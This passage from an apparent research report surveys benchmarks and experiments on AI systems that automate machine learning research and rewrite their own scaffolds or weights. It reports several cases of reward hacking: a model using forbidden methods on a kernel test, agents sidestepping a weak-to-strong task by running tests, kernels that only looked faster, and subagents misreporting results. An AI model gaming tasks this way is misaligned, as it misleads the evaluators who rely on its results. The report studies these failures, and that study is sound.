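The result is strong evidence that a model learns something from practising machine learning engineering that it doesn't fully pick up from general training. The original model could already code, but it still improved a lot. The improvement also extended beyond Kaggle. On NatureBench Lite, a set of tasks that the team kept out of training, the trained model matched the best known result in 70% of cases, compared with 50% for the original. Training a model only on ordinary software and then giving it the machine learning tests would be a better way to check whether skill at writing desktop applications carries over to training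 scripts.

The paper presents this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, without overstating its size. The model learned from its own attempts to build predictors, but it didn't design its own training, and nobody used it to produce a better successor that then repeated the process.

### Agents and experts against the clock

How AI agents compare with human experts depends heavily on how long they work. METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tested both on seven research engineering problems, such as making a kernel faster or tuning a model under tight limits. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

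The models in that comparison are long out of date, so the crossover at eight hours doesn't show a limit for today's agents, but the pattern still helps in interpreting other results. A short deadline favours an agent because it can write and test many versions of a program while a person is still reading the starting code. A person who has understood the problem may keep improving their solution long after an agent has started to repeat itself.

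PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests a different part of the work, turning a written description into a working experiment. An agent receives a machine learning paper and has to write the code and reproduce the results from scratch. The benchmark covers 20 papers and divides them into 8,316 requirements that a grader can mark separately. The best model at the time scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work.

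CORE-Bench is an easier version of the problem, because the agent gets the original code and data and only has to rerun the code and confirm the findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20% of the results in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can fill in details that a paper left out, since the agent already has the code.

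### Training code that runs 50 times faster

The first test in the table above comes closest to measuring whether a model can improve training code. Anthropic runs this test on every model it releases. The model being tested gets a program that trains a small language model using only a CPU. It rewrites the program, checks that the new version still passes a fixed set of correctness tests, times it, and tries again. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, averaged over many attempts.

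Claude Opus 4 reached a speedup of about 3× in May 2025. Opus 4.6 reached 34× in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 reached nearly 70× by July. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

At a 52× speedup, a run that took an hour takes about 70 seconds. The model has to speed up almost every part of the program to achieve this, because the parts it leaves unchanged can account for at most 1.9% of the original running time. Gains of this size usually come from several changes whose speedups multiply. If one change makes a program 8 times faster, another 3 times and another 2 times, the total speedup is 48×.

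The number also depends on how slow the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Anthropic later made a harder version of the test that starts from already optimised code. The company reports that Mythos 5 made that code 8.4 times faster and Opus 5 made it 14.2 times faster. If the starting point was the expert solution that runs at 4×, Opus 5's final code was about 57 times faster than the original program, close to its result on the easier version. The agents therefore found large speed-ups that the expert had missed, which makes the result more impressive than the 52× alone.

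The human figure of 4× is for one working day, so the model's 52× doesn't mean it is 13 times better than a person. On the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a person reaches 4× after an hour, 200× after eight hours and 300× after forty. If people improve at anything like that rate on the training program, they might get far above 4× in a full week. The test does show that the agent reaches large speedups sooner than a person, and that successive models have improved quickly on the same task.

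It also measures only running time. Suppose the original program needs 1,000 steps to bring the loss from 10.8 down to 5. A perfect rewrite still needs 1,000 steps to reach 5, but each step takes less time. The model gets no credit for a learning rule that reaches the same loss in 500 steps, or for choosing better data. As with the Bun port, the old program defines the right answer, and the agent can find out within minutes whether an edit worked.

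Code that runs twice as fast lets a company do twice as many experiments with the same chips. But large companies have usually already removed the obvious waste from their main training programs. If a training run uses 40% of its chips' theoretical maximum speed, rewriting the code can make it at most 2.5 times faster unless the rewrite also changes the arithmetic.

### Tests that also reward better learning

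Some tests let entrants change how the model learns. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on fixed hardware. It grew out of NanoGPT, a short training program by Karpathy. Entrants can make any change that gets the model to the target sooner, whether to the kernels, the network, the starting weights or the rule for updating those weights.

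In 2025, researchers at Meta turned the history of this competition into a benchmark. An agent received the program behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The models of that time struggled, even with detailed hints about the change that people had made. The task mostly tests whether an agent can turn a known idea into working training code, which is harder because a small mistake can cancel the gain.

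Recent models do much better on a related test. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR tested it on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version with tighter limits. Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes the findings. METR called the model's performance particularly impressive and found it markedly better than that of Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5. It considered the result consistent with faster progress than the earlier trend in some skills relevant to AI research. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on very similar tasks, in which case the score may partly reflect practice.

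Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, is a simple loop that anyone with a suitable GPU can run. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures the loss on text kept out of training. The agent keeps the edit if the loss is lower than before; otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. It can run up to 12 trials in an hour and nearly 100 overnight.

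Because training time is fixed at five minutes, an edit can lower the loss either by making each step faster, so the model sees more text, or by helping the model learn more from the same text. The final loss doesn't distinguish between the two, and it may favour small networks or settings that happen to suit one GPU and a very short run. An improvement at that scale can fade in a larger model, as happened with the small starting weights in the previous section.

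Chance is a problem for such loops too. If an agent tries 100 edits that have no real effect, and the loss varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best of the 100 will still look about 0.0025 better than the original. An agent that keeps whatever scores best will then record an improvement that doesn't exist. Rerunning the apparent winners with different random numbers catches most of these errors, but leaves time for fewer new ideas per night. Autoresearch doesn't change the model behind the agent, which also separates it from systems where agents edit their own code.

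PostTrainBench, also from 2026, tests how well agents can post-train models. An agent gets a small pretrained model, a benchmark and ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and has to raise the model's score on that benchmark. It can gather data, choose a training method and decide how to use the time. In the first published results, the best agents improved the models considerably, but on average the models still scored well below the versions post-trained by their developers. The developers had far more time and compute, but they had to make a model that was useful for many purposes, while the agent could train for a single test. The results suggest that agents could already run a basic post-training project alone, but that a company wouldn't have wanted to release the models they produced.

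### How long a task can be

All these tests use different units, which makes it hard to see a trend across them. METR's time horizon puts tasks on one scale, the time that a skilled person needs. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, that range from minutes to many hours of human work. It then fits a curve such as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is 50%. The horizon says nothing about how long the agent itself takes, which may be much less.

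Anthropic cites METR's time horizons for its own Claude models: about 4 minutes for Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. These values are approximate, and the Hindustan Times gave a lower one for early 2025. The increase from 1.5 to 12 hours is three doublings in twelve months, or one every four months. Over a longer period, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

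For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that to locate it. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the horizon lies beyond the data, and small changes in the assumed shape of the curve fitted to the results move the estimate by many hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make because skilled people have to complete them first to establish the human time. Without those tasks, a flat line on METR's chart would not show that progress had stopped.

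An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on to do two days of work unattended. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success and no one to catch the errors, the agent would complete it about 3% of the time. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at an 80% success rate, but even at that rate the agent would complete all five tasks only about a third of the time. The horizon is most useful as a measure of how much work people can sensibly hand over at once and then check.

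### When the goal comes with the task

Anthropic has largely stopped using scored tasks to decide whether its models could automate AI research. It originally used them as a safety check, reasoning that a model that failed simple research tasks could not greatly accelerate research. Opus 5 beat the human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so they can no longer be used to rule out that ability, and Anthropic didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. Yet the company judged that neither model was close to replacing its research staff.

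One explanation is that in every scored test, a person has already done an important part of the work by choosing the problem, deciding which number should go up, and making sure that number reflects the aim. In 2024, The Decoder made this point about the Kaggle tasks, which have clear questions, clean data and simple measures of success. The same is true of the training program that Anthropic's models speed up. In research, finding a measurement worth improving can take longer than improving it. Agents also sometimes raise a score without doing the task, as Opus 4.6 did when it repeatedly used methods that were explicitly forbidden in two parts of the kernel test.

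The cost of feedback also differs. An agent can time a rewritten loop hundreds of times in a day, and can repeat a five-minute training run almost as easily. Each of Lin and colleagues' trials cost far more to run, and researchers who work on the largest models may get only a few attempts at a question. They have to predict which experiment will be informative before they run it. An agent that succeeds through many inexpensive attempts hasn't shown that it can make such predictions.

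METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 support this explanation. The model did best where it had a clear numerical target and plenty of feedback, and remained below expert level on the two tests that needed the most judgment, one of which was an open-ended research task. METR suspected that feedback is scarcer and more expensive in a significant part of AI research than in typical evaluations. It concluded that the model could probably speed up researchers noticeably and automate limited parts of their work, but probably couldn't be relied on to carry out multi-week frontier projects by itself.

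## Experiments in which a system rewrites itself

In most of those tests, including autoresearch, an agent improved a program that people had given it but didn't change itself. Researchers have also built systems that edit their own code and, most recently, their own weights. Experiments with these systems are a more direct test of whether improvements can recurse, but how direct depends on which part of the system changes.

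### Scaffold, training code and weights

An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the code that trains or runs its model, or the model's weights. A new scaffold doesn't change the weights, as in the Bun port, and new training code doesn't affect the model until someone runs it. Changes to the serving code, which runs the trained model for users, can make answers cheaper to produce but normally don't change their content. Editing the weights changes the existing model immediately.

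A better scaffold can raise a system's scores a lot, but the fixed model limits how far. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 20% of independent attempts. A scaffold that allows ten attempts and can reliably recognise a correct answer raises the success rate to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the model's chance is zero, ten thousand attempts won't help. In general, if S(θ, s) is the score of a system with weights θ and scaffold s, no rewriting of the scaffold can take the score above

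max over s of S(θ, s)

New weights can raise this ceiling. Nobody knows how high it is for a given model, so it may be well above what current scaffolds achieve.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and suggests that defining a system's boundary helps in understanding what it can do. The question is worth asking about each experiment, because in some, one model edits another's scaffold, and in one, an intact model edits a damaged copy. A system can succeed at either task without getting better at improving itself.

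### Replacing proof with testing

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known theoretical design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that

E[U | rewrite] > E[U | no rewrite]

where U, the utility, measures how well the machine achieves its goal and E stands for the expected value. Such a machine would never make a change that it expected to do harm. The trouble is finding the proofs. To justify an edit to a training script, the machine would have to prove that a particular network will learn better from particular data, and researchers usually have to find that out by experiment.

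*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how later systems replaced proof with testing. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, uses a fixed language model to rewrite the scaffold code that does the improving. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed model. It keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code and judges them by how well they perform software engineering tasks.

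That choice of test assumes that an agent that is better at fixing programs is also better at fixing itself. This is reasonable for a scaffold, which is ordinary software. It would be riskier for a training script, where models of equal general ability can perform quite differently. Even for scaffolds, the assumption seems to hold only imperfectly. Some later systems choose which agent to rewrite by how well its descendants perform, which would be pointless if an agent's own score already predicted the quality of its rewrites.

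### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

Srikanth and colleagues, who work at the company Weco AI, judged agents by their performance on AI research tasks instead. Their system, AIDE², started with a simplified version of AIDE, the scaffold from the early MLE-bench results, and repeated four steps:

1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best version so far.
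2. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks. It has to train models, write heuristics for hard optimisation problems and improve the scaffolds of other agents. Each task has a budget in dollars that covers both the agent's tokens and the cost of running its programs. The agent sees a public score for each attempt.
3. The agent hands in one solution per task. AIDE² scores the solutions on hidden data and averages the results into a grade, g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T, where r is the hidden score on a task and T is the number of tasks.
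4. If the grade beats the best so far, the rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits. Otherwise AIDE² rejects it.

Because the budget is fixed, a version can't do better just by spending more. In an eight-day run without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which humans spent two years engineering, scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

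A count of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. If the grades of 100 versions were random draws with no upward trend, the run would still set about four new records after the first version (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2). The results on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection are more convincing:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
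|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, score) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle, average percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent did clearly better than the starting one on the first three benchmarks. It clearly beat the production agent only on ALE-Bench, since the difference between them on MLE-bench and FML-Bench was about the margin of error or smaller. The weather benchmark has one task, which each agent attempted three times. Both rewritten agents found much the same improvement to the forecasting program every time, while the starting agent and the production agent each found a comparable one at most once.

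AIDE² did not improve faster in later rounds than in earlier ones. It accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and most of the gain on the outside benchmarks came by step 47. After that, only the ALE-Bench score rose clearly.

There was also no strong reason to expect acceleration, because the improvements never reached the agent that proposed them. Throughout the run, the outer agent was Weco's production agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, and the agents it rewrote ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The "self" in Salvaggio's question was therefore code that another agent kept editing.

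The team then tested whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents, which would be necessary for growth to accelerate. They gave the outer role to the agent from step 47 in three runs of 50 steps, and to the production agent in three more. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The rewritten agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They considered the extra runs needed to settle it too expensive.

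### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts could descend from one early idea. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as a conservative edit or an aggressive rewrite. It mostly chooses between them with a standard rule called UCB1, which in its usual form picks the strategy with the highest value of

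x̄ + √(2 ln N / n)

where x̄ is the strategy's average score so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it and N is the number of tries in total. The second term is large for strategies that the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them. Every five steps it also takes the best program and continues it under a different strategy.

The starting agent put every earlier program and its output into each prompt, and some runs crashed when the prompt became too long for the model to read. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for further attempts.

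One added rule, meant to avoid choosing a program that had scored well by luck, never changed a choice in the benchmark runs. Another edit repaired a scoring script that failed all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. This sensible repair could explain part of the rise in the grade without any improvement in research skill, but it can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested other models in the two scaffolds, with a larger budget. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while the far more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting one. A good scaffold can therefore make up for a weaker model on some tasks. But on MLE-bench, the final scaffold did not measurably change the score of Fable 5, the strongest model tested on that benchmark. Fable 5 may have been near its ceiling on those tasks, or the rewrites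 may have suited Gemini 3 Flash in particular, since AIDE² used that model to select them.

### The cost of checking

Testing a rewrite in AIDE² takes far more resources than proposing it. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this kind of resource use in agents that update their notes, skills or scaffold while working through a series of tasks. The "RSI tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself rather than do the tasks. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the study covers only the outer layers of a system.

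The team compared elaborate methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, the simple agent looks at its failures and revises a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it then reads before each later task. It doesn't test the note. These are the results for 89 tasks in a computer terminal, using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for tasks (millions) | Tokens for self-improvement (millions) |
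|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 69.7% | 186 | 0 |
| Simple note | 78.7% | 214 | 0.3 |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the scaffold) | 77.5% | 184 | 578 |
| EvoSkill (builds a library of skills) | 71.9% | 182 | 716 |

The simple note and Meta-Harness did about equally well, differing by one task out of 89, but Meta-Harness used more than three times as many tokens in total. Across two kinds of task and two models, the simple note matched or beat the three methods that used the most tokens, while using 66% to 71% fewer on average. Verification accounted for 75% to 94% of those methods' tax, mostly from rerunning old and new versions on tasks they had already done. More than half of Meta-Harness's tax went on versions that no later task used.

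The expensive methods would do better over a longer series of tasks. The agents that Meta-Harness produced used about 30 million fewer tokens on the 89 tasks than the agent with the simple note. If that saving continued and Meta-Harness stopped making changes, its total token use would match that of the simple note after about 1,600 more tasks. A company that improves a scaffold once and gives it to many customers could easily reach that number. The result is mainly evidence against systems that keep testing themselves during short stretches of work.

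### Rewriting the code behind the model

An early experiment let a system modify more than the scaffold. In *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) built a code-writing model that could modify its own source code, including its network's design and size and how it learned. They reported that it improved its own performance and programmed smaller models for other tasks, and they called it the first practical self-programming AI system. It resembles the loop that the forum commenter imagined for Codex, because its edits could change the network itself. The experiment is best read as a demonstration that the steps can run in sequence, since a gain from one self-edit doesn't show whether the improved system is better at making the next one.

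AlphaEvolve, a more recent system from Google DeepMind, designs algorithms by searching through a population of programs and testing candidates against a measurable goal. Its uses include speeding up GPU kernels. Chen and colleagues cite it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

A faster kernel can help the company train its next model, within the limits of any training speed-up, but it doesn't make the current model better at finding kernels. People also still design most of AlphaEvolve's search procedure.

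### Models that edit their own weights

When a language model contributes to its own training, it usually chooses the data or the settings, and gradient descent then computes the new weights. In a system called SEAL, for example, the model writes its own training examples and picks the settings for a short training run. In two papers from November 2026, the model instead writes the changes to its weights itself, without a training run.

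In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. In each session the model could write Python code, run itself up to 20 times and compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocked it from calculating gradients.

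In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had hit the length limit, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it didn't know when to stop. It recorded the numbers inside its eighth layer for 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction u, scaled to length 1. It then changed the layer's two output matrices by the rule

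W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

For any input x, the layer's output along u, the direction associated with unfinished answers, is uᵀWx. The edit reduces this by 5%, to 0.95 uᵀWx, and leaves the output in every perpendicular direction unchanged. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a check: the software tested each edit once on problems set aside for this purpose, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions with this check, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, which raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points to 63.8%. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single GPU.

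The improvement seems to come largely from finishing more answers. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens, while the edited model solved it. That helps users, but it is closer to fixing a fault than to learning new mathematics. Each session also began with the original weights, so the best edit was made by the original model, not by one that earlier edits had improved.

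In a separate test, the team overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which cut the model's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values in a copy of itself were corrupted, searched for abnormally large weights and found one 1,397 times the typical size in its matrix. It capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised accuracy to 33%. Capping only the matrix it had correctly identified would have raised accuracy to 55%, but the model's own tests didn't lead it to that better repair.

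Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights and stopped working. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. However, each smaller model had only one session per task, so there is little evidence for the size at which the ability first appears.

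Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, describe SelfWrite, a system in which a model's edits to its own weights accumulate over many rounds. In each round, eight separate sessions of the current model each proposed an edit. The software tested all eight edits on the same 500 hidden problems and merged the best one into the model if it helped. The edited model then proposed the next round's edits. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to a system rewriting itself, because the edits are made to the same weights that generate them.

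SelfWrite started from Qwen3.8-27B, and its five rounds produced gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 percentage points. Each score is based on four answers to each of 500 problems, so the third-round gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000. Each round also chose the best of eight candidates on the same problems, which favours candidates that scored well by luck. On a separate set of 500 problems not used for selection, the total gain was 1.45 points instead of 2.50, and Zhang and Li give no margin of error for that figure. The loop worked, but its gains were small and generally shrank over the rounds.

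### A test from outside

Both AIDE² and SelfWrite depend on a test that the system can't see or rewrite, and people chose the problems and the measure of success. There is good evidence that the hidden test is needed. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the best agent so far on the public scores but lost to it on the hidden ones. A loop that relied on the public scores could have accepted many false improvements.

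Hidden tests may also discourage cheating more generally. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up GPU kernels, a task not used in the selection, and then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a result as reward hacking if a kernel looked faster when tested alone but crashed in the training program or lost more than half of its speedup there. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% with the starting agent to 32% with the final one. The team couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible.

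Salvaggio expects trouble when a loop has no such outside source. He compares such a loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because the agents in a swarm are usually copies of the same model and share its blind spots. Lin and colleagues observed something similar when Qwen learned to please a judge that received no new results. Chen and colleagues also report that models correcting their own answers without outside feedback mostly fail to fix their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Nearly all newer systems therefore rely on a check such as running the code.

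*Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. To train a model on open-ended research tasks that have no answer key, the researchers used Qwen3.6-27B as worker, manager and judge. The model first designs a team of copies of itself, specifying what each copy does and what it must report. It runs the team on a task, judges whether the result beats the best so far, and revises the design. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the work it rated highest, and the new version takes over all three roles.

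After two cycles, the model's score per output token on four public research benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%, though the loudspeaker comparison would suggest a decline. Dividing the work among copies with different roles may supply some of the variety that Salvaggio thinks such loops lack. But two cycles are too few to tell whether the judge would stay accurate. Lee and colleagues also still needed a stronger model from outside the loop to judge the final results and determine whether the model had improved.

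## Trials of open-ended research

In those experiments, people chose the measure of success for every system, but research often starts with only a question. For example, suppose a hospital uses a neural network to make predictions from patient records, and its patient population gradually changes. How could the hospital tell that the network has become less accurate before anyone knows the right answers?

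A researcher has to choose a hypothesis, for example that some signal inside the network changes when its predictions get worse. They then decide what would count as evidence. In this example, they need some datasets where accuracy fell and others where the data changed but accuracy didn't fall. If the signal doesn't distinguish the two, the researcher has to judge whether the idea is wrong or the test was too weak. At the end, they must decide whether they have answered the question. Research judgment matters most in these decisions, and no program returns a score after each one.

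### Two unpublished papers as a test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions, one of them much like this report's. Both came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors could grade the results as if reviewing for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

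The first question was about TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN becomes less accurate but not when the data changes harmlessly. It also had to explain why the method depended on features that other kinds of model lack. The second question was whether a language model's "persona" can be split into traits that people can measure and adjust separately by changing its weights.

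Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, its own virtual computer and access to the web. It could start subagents, including one that read each finished draft and filled in a NeurIPS review form, and it could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The team intervened to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for clearer writing.

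The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a six-point scale. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, and their median estimate was 30%.

### Sound engineering, poor decisions

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. Most of the collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar setup with the older Opus 4.6 had built and released an iPhone app by itself, but the agents in this trial could not finish a research project.

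The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them. The problems began when the first tests failed. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that signals inside TabPFN offer no advantage for this purpose. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

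This agent proposed an alternative alarm that uses only TabPFN's predictions. On artificial changes to the data, the alarm beat two published methods and reached an AUROC of 0.76. AUROC is the chance that the alarm ranks a random harmful change above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On real changes, its AUROC fell to 0.60, and the paper didn't compare it with the published methods there.

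The personas agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. Much later, it compared its method with a rival method given the same training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim.

Both agents received plenty of criticism, but neither changed course. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, including that the agent had hand-picked its traits. But it listed serious and trivial complaints together, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, an author of the original personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

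Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data went against them, and the main agent caught the errors when subagents misreported results.

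### A second model and a sample of two

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its draft and the work resumed. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. By the time it began to test one properly, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It did better in finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small, and its paper again reported a negative result without a new contribution.

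Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. If an agent could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, as the collaborators guessed, it would still fail on both questions 49% of the time. The records of the agents' work are more informative than the number of rejections, because the same mistakes occurred on both questions and, for one question, with both models.

The grading could also be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had no option to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative paper. The original authors had months, but more time would probably not have helped agents that stopped early. Stronger models might have done better. The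 team plans further trials with newer models. It couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits what that model can do in frontier AI research.

### One paper out of three

An AI system has written a paper that passed peer review. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs the experiments and writes up the results. Its developers entered three of its papers in blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, another major machine learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues recount that one scored above the acceptance threshold and that the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

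Peer review is noisy, though. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If three weak papers each have a one-in-five chance of acceptance, at least one will be accepted about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). The workshop result therefore shows that an AI system can complete the whole process and sometimes satisfy reviewers, but not that it can do so reliably.

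### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic's trials produced much stronger results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

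PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

Here P is the student's accuracy after training with the new method, P_weak is the teacher's accuracy, and P_strong is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If P_weak is 60% and P_strong is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 shared their findings and code, and reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. One of their more unusual methods reached 0.75. It scored each training example partly by whether the strong model's internal representation placed it near others with the same label, then trained on the best-scoring half.

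People gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and the agents then chose their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers.

The methods only partly carried over to new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, gives the best method a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

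The agents also looked for ways around the problem. On the coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, one agent realised it could run the program against tests and read off the answer without the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries. They had expected some cheating and tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data, but the agents found some they had missed.

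### Ten alignment failures

A later trial from Anthropic comes closer to the work of improving training code. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote programs that post-trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data. The team also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

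For each failure, three to five benchmarks measured the behaviour in different ways. On each benchmark, a separate program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. If a method achieves half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero. This stops an agent from succeeding by fixing only one narrow version of the problem.

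On all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements persisted when the team applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, a better record than the weak-to-strong methods had.

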